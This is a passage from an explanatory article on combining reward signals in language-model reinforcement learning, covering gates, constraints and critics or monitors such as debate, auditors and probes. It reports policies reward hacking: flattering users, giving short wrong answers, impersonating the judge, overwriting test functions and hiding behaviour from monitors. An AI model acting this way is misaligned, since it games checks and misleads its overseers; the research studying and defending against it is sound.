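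Each change had looked beneficial on its own. But adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. If a reward is the average of two signals, each counts for half, and adding another cuts each one's share to a third. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and gave neither the weights nor the results of a run without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's reviewers missed the problem because the automated test results looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and no release test measured flattery.

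### What each rule rewards

A developer might mainly want correct answers but also prefer short ones. In this example, the correctness score is the *primary* signal, P, the brevity score is the *secondary* signal, S, and each is either 1 or 0. The table shows the reward each type of answer gets under four simple rules.

| Rule | Formula | Wrong and long | Wrong and short | Right and long | Right and short |
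|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | (P + S) / 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.9P + 0.1S | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Minimum | min(P, S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | P(1 + S) / 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The equal sum gives the same score to a short wrong answer and a long right one, while the weighted sum scores the right one nine times as high. The *minimum* rewards only answers that are both right and short. Worst-case scoring in an ensemble also takes the lowest score, but uses it as a cautious estimate of a single quality rather than to require two. The minimum's drawback is that a long right answer gets no reward, so a policy that can't yet write short right answers gets no credit for solving the problem. The *gate* gives that credit and rewards brevity only in right answers.

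Another option is to normalise each signal separately. GRPO normally adds the signals first and normalises only the total, which can erase differences. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a prompt. If one satisfies neither signal and the other satisfies one, their totals are 0 and 1, and their advantages are −1 and 1. If the better answer satisfies both signals, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each signal within the group before adding them, which gives −1 and 1 in the first case but −2 and 2 in the second. A final normalisation across the batch stops the advantages from growing as developers add signals. In a task where the policy had to call software tools, GDPO did better than GRPO on both correctness and format.

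Separate normalisation doesn't give correctness any priority, though. Suppose one of eight answers is right but long, and the other seven are wrong but short. The right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for brevity. These cancel, so the policy learns nothing from this example. Adding the two rewards with equal weight before normalising has the same result, because every answer has the same total. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, standard GRPO would give the right answer an advantage of 2.65.

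### Limits instead of exchange rates

A weighted sum trades qualities off at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain in one can make up for any loss in another. A constraint instead sets a minimum or maximum for a signal.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints because the signals in a mixture stop being useful at different points. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, the model's average score on several other automatic measures of text quality rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which this score starts to fall the *proxy point*. When they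 used both rewards together, the best pair of reward values differed from the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. A developer therefore can't find the right limits by testing each signal alone.

To enforce the limits, the method learns the weights during training:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu_i \ge 0}\ J_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\bigl(J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\bigr)$$

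J₀ is the policy's average main reward, J_i its average score on signal i, and θ_i the threshold for that signal. While J_i is below the threshold, the signal's weight μ_i rises. Once J_i is above it, the weight falls, eventually to zero. This constraint sets a minimum score, and reversing the inequality sets a maximum. An equality constraint holds the signal at its proxy point, and the weight can then become negative, so training pushes an excessive score back down.

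Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints prevented overoptimisation and improved the final evaluation scores. The method needs some measure of true quality to locate the proxy points, which it does using either several complete runs or a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run. They tested only one small model and used automatic measures instead of human judgement.

At Meta, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, applied constraints to individual answers instead of averages. Their method, CGPO (constrained generative policy optimisation), combines a reward model with a "mixture of judges", some of them rule-based programs and others language models. An answer that fails any judge counts as a violation. The policy should maximise the reward model's score r subject to two conditions:

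$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(y \text{ passes every judge}) = 1,\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

Training raises the probability of answers that pass every judge and score well with the reward model. Two of the three versions of the algorithm also lower the probability of answers that violate a constraint and score low. The researchers chose the constraints to cover known weaknesses of each reward model. Math answers had to be correct, because the reward model sometimes gave wrong solutions high scores, and replies to harmless requests could not be refusals. The researchers also separated the prompts by task and gave each task its own reward model, judges and settings, so that helpfulness and safety scores wouldn't compete on the same prompt.

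Starting from Llama 3 70B, CGPO outperformed PPO by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, 5% on the coding test HumanEval, and 2% on two sets of mathematics problems. PPO's coding scores fell sharply after a certain number of training steps, while CGPO's kept improving. But besides its combining rule, CGPO also included more information about correctness, separate settings for each task and new training algorithms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

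Requiring every judge to approve an answer also means rejecting more good ones. If five judges each wrongly reject 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of good answers fail. Each judge also covers only the flaw it was designed to catch, so an exploit nobody foresaw can pass all of them.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for each. Both add up to 2, although the first may be dangerous. A rule with diminishing returns separates them by making low scores count for more than high ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding:

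$$R = \sum_i \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - c_i)}}$$

Here c_i is a reference level for signal i. With both reference levels set to zero, the unbalanced answer scores −2.15 and the balanced one −0.63. Each fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of beating an answer at the reference level on that quality. Adding the logarithms multiplies these probabilities, giving 12% for the unbalanced answer and 53% for the balanced one. The sum therefore works like a logical AND, since an answer scores well only if it does well on both qualities. The researchers report substantial improvements from using this sum to train models to be both helpful and harmless.

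Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a similar idea from economics, where each extra loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty. In their best-performing version, a score r becomes

$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

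They set the threshold τ to 0 and the penalty factor β to 2, transformed only the harmlessness score, and added helpfulness unchanged. The unbalanced answer's harmlessness score of −2 becomes −4, for a total of 0, while the balanced answer totals ln 2 + 1, or about 1.69.

They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on the transformed reward and compared it with one trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged the answers. Excluding ties, the first model won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%.

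The extra penalty for low scores mattered more than the diminishing returns. Removing the diminishing returns lowered harmlessness slightly and raised helpfulness slightly. Removing the extra penalty also lowered harmlessness slightly, but helpfulness dropped sharply because the policy often avoided answering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned their transformation but compared it with an equal-weight sum, so a sum with more weight on harmlessness might have achieved part of the gain.

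### A gate in a search engine

RedNote, a Chinese social platform, uses a gate to train the model that writes answers in its AI search. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, divide the signals into basic requirements, such as factual grounding and correct format, and further qualities, such as richness and conciseness. The reward is

$$R = U \times \sqrt[m]{g_1\, g_2 \cdots g_m}, \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}$$

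The m scores s_i, each between 0 and 1, measure how well an answer meets the requirements, and U is a weighted average of its other qualities. The constant δ, set to 0.01, keeps a single score of zero from making the whole reward zero. Since the root multiplies U, improving the other qualities raises the reward less when the answer fails a requirement.

Under this gate, an answer that fails one requirement still keeps part of its reward, and it keeps more when there are more requirements. An answer that completely fails one of three requirements and fully meets the other two keeps 21% of its reward. With ten requirements, an answer that completely fails only one keeps 63%.

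Compared with a weighted sum of the same signals, the gate raised the average score for avoiding hallucinations from 0.971 to 0.984 and the score for handling evidence from 0.586 to 0.709. It improved six of the seven groups of scores, while basic answer quality fell from 0.991 to 0.988. The same reward system had trained both policies, so these scores can't rule out reward hacking. Human experts also preferred the gated policy's answers to those of several baselines on 1,000 queries. In a live test, users had to repeat their searches 2.81% less often with the gated policy than with the existing production model, but this doesn't show whether the gate was better than a weighted sum.

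### Why the easier signal wins

In October 2026, Li, Woo and colleagues proved in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a large class of rules can favour the secondary signal even when both signals are accurate. They call a rule *symmetric* if swapping the values of the two signals never changes the reward. An equal sum is symmetric, but a sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is not.

Their proof considers a single prompt and a policy that can answer quickly, answer carefully, or do something that earns nothing. A quick answer is always short and has a probability η of being right. A careful answer has the same probability η of being both short and right. Otherwise it is long, and is right with probability ρ. If f(P, S) is the combined reward, the quick method's average exceeds the careful method's by

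$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr]$$

The gap is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the rule rewards satisfying one signal more than satisfying neither. When η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, careful answers are right 91% of the time and quick ones only 10%. Yet P + S averages 1.10 for quick answers and 1.01 for careful ones, because quick answers are always short, while careful answers are sometimes wrong.

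Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's expected updates then drive the probability of the quick method towards 1, whatever the starting policy. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45% chance of using the careful method and a 5% chance of using the quick one. The careful method gained at first, but the quick one later took over. A developer who checked accuracy early in such a run would have seen it improve.

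The algorithm worked correctly here, since quick answers have the higher total reward. Whether the result is reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. If only correctness matters, the true reward falls from 0.91 to 0.10, but if brevity is just as valuable, the quick method is the better choice.

### Why a small weight is not enough

The obvious solution is to give the secondary signal a small weight, w. But suppose that none of eight answers is right and only one is short. That answer earns w and the others earn nothing. The mean reward is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short answer's GRPO advantage is

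$$\frac{w - w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The weight cancels when every answer in a group is wrong. Apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator, a weight of 0.01 then encourages the short wrong answer as strongly as a weight of 1. HERO's narrow reward range has the same problem when the checker rejects every answer. A small weight therefore protects correctness only in groups that contain a right answer, and not on the hardest prompts.

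Giving a flawed reward signal a small weight does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting it. Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters for correct answers and also for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. They gave the second signal weights from 0.1 to 0.5. In every run, nearly all the final answers eventually became negative, though a smaller weight delayed this collapse. A version with 4 billion parameters did not collapse at a weight of 0.1, so a weight that is safe for one model can fail for another.

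Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage in the example would be 7w/8, which does shrink with the weight. In the researchers' calculations, the careful method then wins if the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. However, when they trained language models without the division, they used only sums with equal weights, and nearly all of those runs collapsed. Using a small weight without the division could be a simple remedy, but these experiments don't test it.

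### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues' own remedy, *trust-anchored gating* (TAG), uses a gate:

$$R = P\,\frac{1+\lambda S}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, this is the gate in the first table. If no answer in a group is right, every reward is zero, so brevity has no influence. They prove that in the same simplified setting, training now converges to the careful method for any positive λ, provided careful answers are sometimes right.

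TAG also includes a procedure for selecting which signal controls the gate. It trains a separate copy of the policy on each signal for 300 steps and measures each copy's KL divergence per token from the starting model. The signal that moves its copy least becomes the *anchor*, on the reasoning that a shortcut, such as giving the same answer to every question, takes a policy far from its usual text. Correctness became the anchor in every test, and the other signals moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. But the procedure could also select a useless signal, because a score that is the same for every answer would not move the policy at all.

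The main tests used hard math problems and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. One set of runs added a reward for answers under 200 tokens, and another added the reward for negative final answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. *Pass@4* is the probability that at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length (tokens) | Pass@4 with reward for negative answers |
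|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Learned penalty | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gate (TAG) | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every rule except the gate produced a policy that just guessed a number, and about a fifth of the guesses were right. The starting model did worse, probably because the token limit cut off many of its solutions, so training on correctness alone is the better comparison.

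The proof doesn't cover the minimum, because the minimum gives no reward for satisfying only one signal, so its failure probably has a different cause. Only 0.3% of the starting model's answers were both right and short, so reasoned solutions almost never earned a reward, and guessing was the easiest way to satisfy both signals. The gate still rewarded right answers when they were long, so the policy could first learn to solve the problems.

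The learned penalty failed under a constraint that required at least half of the answers to be short. Once the policy exceeded that level, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps. Training continued on correctness alone, but the policy didn't return to reasoning. This run set a minimum for brevity but no maximum, so it doesn't test whether constraints can stop a signal from rising too far.

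Adding diminishing returns with a log-sigmoid transformation didn't help either. A pass-or-fail signal still has only two values after the transformation, so the total rises by equal steps and GRPO produces exactly the same advantages as with the plain sum. The transformation's inventors designed it for graded scores, and this result doesn't count against that use. A weak KL penalty also failed to prevent the collapse, while a very strong one stopped the policy from learning.

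Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a single try was lower with the gate, at 43.8% compared with 50.3% after training on correctness alone. The share of answers that were short and wrong was higher, at 37% compared with 8%, even though such answers get no reward under the gate. A likely reason is that the policy can't predict which short solutions will be right, so it learns to write shorter solutions in general.

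In programming tasks, Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Pass@4 for Qwen3-4B was 0.593 when trained on correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gate. The gate also produced somewhat faster programs than training on correctness alone. With a 30-billion-parameter model and the reward for negative answers, the sum matched training on correctness for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4% accuracy, a failure that a short trial could have missed. The gate reached 71.1%.

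The gate's advantage was less clear for two Llama models trained with a brevity reward. Both reached 76.6% accuracy when trained on correctness alone. With the gate, they reached 65.7% and 62.7%, and with the learned penalty both stayed above 60%.

The proof covers one prompt, three ways of answering and exact average updates, and in some of the calculations the takeover needs a million steps. The secondary rewards in the experiments were also partly artificial. A brevity target is realistic, but few developers would deliberately reward negative numbers. The results show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen with ordinary rewards.

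The gate also needs a reliable primary signal. In these experiments, that signal came from known answers or unit tests. If it came from a judge that accepts "Thought Process:" as a correct answer, the gate would give that response full reward, including the bonus for brevity. No exact check like a known answer or unit test exists for the conversations that went wrong in the GPT-4o incident.

Finally, the signals measure different qualities. If a checker and a reward model both estimate correctness, a gate controlled by the checker discards the reward model's score whenever the checker rejects an answer. On the train question, it would discard the score for C, the right answer in unusual wording. HERO gained most of its accuracy from ranking rejected answers, which a strict gate can't do.

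### Changing the weights during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (September 2026) describe the same failure but propose a different remedy in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had switched to short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points each, while a right answer that misses the format and length targets earns only 1.

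Their method, AMRP (adaptive multi-reward projection), keeps the sum but recalculates the weights during training. With the default settings, it first gives each signal a priority

$$U_i = \ln\!\left(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\right)\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\ln\!\left(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\right)$$

and then sets the weights in proportion to these priorities, so that they average 1. Here μ_i is the signal's recent average, μ̄ the mean of those averages, σ_i the signal's standard deviation and Δ_i its latest change. A signal therefore gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving.

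Suppose accuracy is stuck at 10% while format and length are steady at 95%. The weights become about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the other two. A right answer that misses the format and length targets now earns about 2.87, and a wrong answer that meets them earns about 0.13.

The next table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition and mathematics problems. The starting model scored 55.9%.

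| Weights | GRPO | GDPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 37.5% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Fixed weights left the model worse than before under all three algorithms, but the decline was by far the largest under GRPO. This fits the explanation that adding the signals before normalising them within a group makes the problem worse, although the algorithms also differ in other ways. Giving accuracy a fixed weight twice that of each other signal raised GRPO's result only to 45.9%.

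The average of the three scores would have led a developer to the wrong conclusion. It was higher for fixed weights under GRPO (75.4) than for AMRP (66.8), because the policy trained with AMRP missed the format and length targets more often. The main comparison also lacks a run trained on accuracy alone, so it doesn't show whether the two extra rewards were worth including.

AMRP helped less when the signals already rose together. On open-ended requests, where the rewards were a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP raised the average score from 78.9 to 79.5. The same reward model supplied the final scores, so even this small gain may not mean better answers.

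AMRP removes the need to choose a primary signal, but it relies on the assumption that a lagging signal deserves more weight. That was true in the mathematics runs, where accuracy was the hardest target. With Li and colleagues' reward for negative answers, the useless signal would usually lag, so AMRP would tend to increase its weight. Small weights would also still cancel in groups where no answer is right. Such groups were probably less common in Yuan and colleagues' runs, because their model could already solve many problems, while Li and colleagues' starting model solved only about 5% within its token limit. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP balances rewards without checking whether they are valid.

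## Does adding a critic or a monitor work better than adding another score?

Averages, weighted sums and gates only combine existing scores. If every judge on a panel overlooks the error in D, the polished wrong answer to the train question, no way of combining their scores will reveal it. A *critic* is a language model that reads the answer and writes an objection for the judge, such as "2 hours 30 minutes is 2.5 hours, not 2.3". The judge can then check that claim instead of searching the whole solution for a mistake. A *monitor* also reads the answer, but it checks for signs of exploitation instead of judging quality, and training withholds or reduces the reward for answers it flags.

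### When a critic helps a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles with known solutions, without training any model. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model wrote the answers and the critiques, and the weaker one judged the answers. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers after reading only the stronger model's defence of them.

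The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers that it rejected stayed about the same. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the solution less often when they had a critique to read, and treated the objection as an opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be better than the judge at spotting errors, and that the judge has to verify what the critic writes. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference.

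A developer can measure both conditions before training starts. But these tests used fixed models, and in training the policy adapts to the critic.

### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) is the most direct published test of a critic as part of a training reward. The team used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

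Each round of the debate had three steps:

1. The policy wrote a solution, after private reasoning that nobody else could read.
2. The same policy, with different instructions, acted as the critic and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read the question, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.

The solution's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critique's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles updated the same network, so the critic improved along with the solver. The researchers hid the correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained the policy with the judge alone, and once with the correct answers as the reward to estimate the best result they could hope for.

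| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the critic's share of the possible improvement is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage is less certain than the gain because the upper figure comes from a single run. It would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is too high because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

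The experiment also didn't compare the critic with a panel of judges. The critic improved on eight votes from one judge, but it might not beat eight votes from eight different judges.

### A judge that stays accurate

The critic's effect after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with the critic levelled off and stayed near its peak. Judges are needed for tasks without answer keys, where a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so would probably train too long and miss the judge-alone peak of 72.6%.

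To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.61. If the policy then learns to be more persuasive and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95 but the MCC falls to 0.15. Plain accuracy falls only from 84% to 71%, which makes the judge look better than it is.

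With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily. The policy learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation didn't appear, although the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

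Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the two roles balanced, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The debate policy therefore had less opportunity to exploit the judge by any given step. Training with the judge alone at the same lower rate would show how much this matters. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

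The critic also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge deteriorated fastest alone, more slowly with a critique, and slowest with both a critique and a rebuttal by the solver. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critique. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

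### Critics that win with bad arguments

A critic earns its reward by persuading the judge, so it can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton on the same experiment, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. All the successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalised any excess. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

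Even with the limit, many critiques were poor. Some correctly pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem or declared in capital letters that the solution had a catastrophic flaw. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it lost the round if it agreed with a correct solution.

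Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic won with spurious objections and increasingly exploited the judge during training. The solver's accuracy still rose. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which the policy could mostly solve already, and made them harder by limiting the length of its reasoning.

A solver can improve even when its critic argues in bad faith. Suppose the critic's arguments lower the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 40%, and of wrong ones from 50% to 10%. Right answers still receive more reward than wrong ones, so a method like GRPO still encourages them. If the critic wins every time, right and wrong answers receive the same reward and the solver stops learning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty because the solver can still learn despite it. After training,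 they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the debate.

It isn't clear whether the critic has to learn during training. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in a test that used best-of-n instead of training. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed the effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference. The main tests covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit. Best-of-n also selects answers separately for each question, so it can't reproduce a policy that learns a trick on one problem and uses it on the next.

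The group also checked whether the extra text alone explained the gains, by giving the solver as many additional reasoning tokens as the debate used. Debate remained better on programming and visual puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on formal proofs.

One remedy for spurious objections is to check them. In *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, the critic names one specific likely fault, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. An external tool then tests that claim, so the critic can't increase its reward by using forceful language. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

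An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote biographies in which 88.9% of the stated facts were correct, up from 65.3% before training. Training with a reward model instead raised accuracy to 72.3%. Training by checking every fact raised it to 86.7% but needed almost six times as many checks. Both fact-checking methods trained the model with the same tool that scored the final biographies, which favours them over the reward model.

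The experiment also supports training the critic. On programming tasks, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%. With biographies and a smaller model, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but only because the policy wrote fewer facts, including fewer correct ones. The method depends on a reliable checking tool. When the researchers replaced the tool's verdicts with random ones, the model ended up slightly worse than before training.

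### Training an auditor on deliberate exploits

A monitor needs examples of exploitation to learn from, and a developer may not know in advance what exploits will look like. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) generate these examples by training two models, a *Hacker* and an *Auditor*, against each other. The Hacker is a language model that earns reward for answers that a fixed reward model scores highly and the Auditor fails to flag. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability, A, that an answer is genuine. It learns from human-preferred answers and from Hacker answers with suspiciously high scores.

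The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

This gate removes reward for suspected exploitation rather than for failure on a primary signal. With γ = 2, an answer keeps 81% of its reward if the Auditor assigns a 90% probability that it is genuine, and 4% if the Auditor assigns a 20% probability. The formula needs positive scores because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

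The Auditor uses information that the reward model's final score discards. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the score alone could hardly separate them. The Auditor gave the same groups average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21, respectively.

The experiments covered three kinds of exploit. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. *Sycophancy* is how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. *Gaming* is how often it manipulated visible tests or hard-coded their answers instead of solving the programming problem.

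| Training | Sycophancy | Average summary length (tokens) | Gaming | Programs that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| One reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

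This comparison comes closest to directly testing whether a monitor works better than another score, and the monitor clearly did. But it had an advantage, because the researchers checked its examples of genuine answers against objective measures for each task, which the averaged reward models didn't have. The comparison with the retrained reward model is fairer, since both methods learned from the Hacker's answers, and the Auditor still cut gaming by a further 14 points. Even with the gate, the gaming rate was 18.4%, far above the starting model's 3.8%.

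An Auditor protects best against the kind of exploit it was trained on. In another set of runs, the gaming rate was 61.3% without an Auditor, 19.6% with one trained on programming, and 48.2% with one trained on sycophancy.

At the chosen settings, the Auditor misclassified about 4% to 9% of high-scoring answers in each direction, mistaking genuine answers for exploits and exploits for genuine answers. Its average AUC for telling the two apart was 0.82. These measurements must come from different sets of answers, because the reported error rates for sycophancy alone imply an AUC of at least 0.85, above the reported 0.82. AUC also doesn't reliably predict how well the Auditor limits gaming. Two weaker versions both had an average AUC of 0.70, but gaming was 25.8% with one and 42.6% with the other.

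### Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out

Training can respond to a flag in two simple ways. It can subtract a *penalty* from the reward, or *screen out* the flagged answer so it doesn't affect the update. Penalising flagged behaviour can train a policy to hide it rather than stop. Screening puts less pressure on the policy, but it also discourages the exploit less, and any exploit the monitor misses still receives its full reward.

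In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two by training a 4-billion-parameter policy ten times in each setup. In their main task, the policy earned 0.5 for a program that ran and another 3 for passing the tests, but it could also earn the 3 by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking. The monitor was either a prompted judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

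Simple arithmetic gives the accuracy that a penalty needs. Suppose the monitor is right with probability a on hacks and honest attempts alike, the penalty is 3, and a share s of honest attempts succeed. The average rewards are

$$R_{\text{hack}} = 3.5 - 3a, \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.35, the reward is 0.8 for hacking and 1.25 for honest work. Honest work gets the higher reward whenever a is above 1 − s/2. At the policy's initial success rate of 20%, accuracy must therefore exceed 90%. On easier problems, where the success rate is 49%, about 76% is enough. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold on the harder problems to 70%.

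These thresholds assume that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by randomly flipping correct labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Most runs with a simple penalty from a real monitor still ended in hacking. A real monitor misses particular kinds of answer, and the policy learns to produce more of them, so accuracy on a fixed test is again a poor predictor of how well the monitor will work during training.

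Adding more judges might not have fixed this. In three runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. More capable judges did hold up better. The policy solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, although the two monitors had performed similarly before training.

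Whether penalties or screening worked better depended on the monitor. With probes, screening kept the policy's internal activations from shifting in ways that made the probe less accurate, so Wong and colleagues recommend screening for probes. Hacking could still spread through answers the probe had missed from the start. With judges, screening had no benefit. Larger and more frequent penalties prevented more hacking, but when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and its weight was doubled, the policy ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of the runs.

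The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers, used easier problems, and either chose a stronger judge or screened with the probe. On medical questions, where the policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both monitors cut such answers by more than 20 percentage points, to about the level of training without the loophole. On biographies, where the policy could gain by inventing details, the judge cut hacking by 86 points but the probe by only 9. Screening with the probe was slightly less effective there than using it as a penalty, so the recommendation may not hold for every task.

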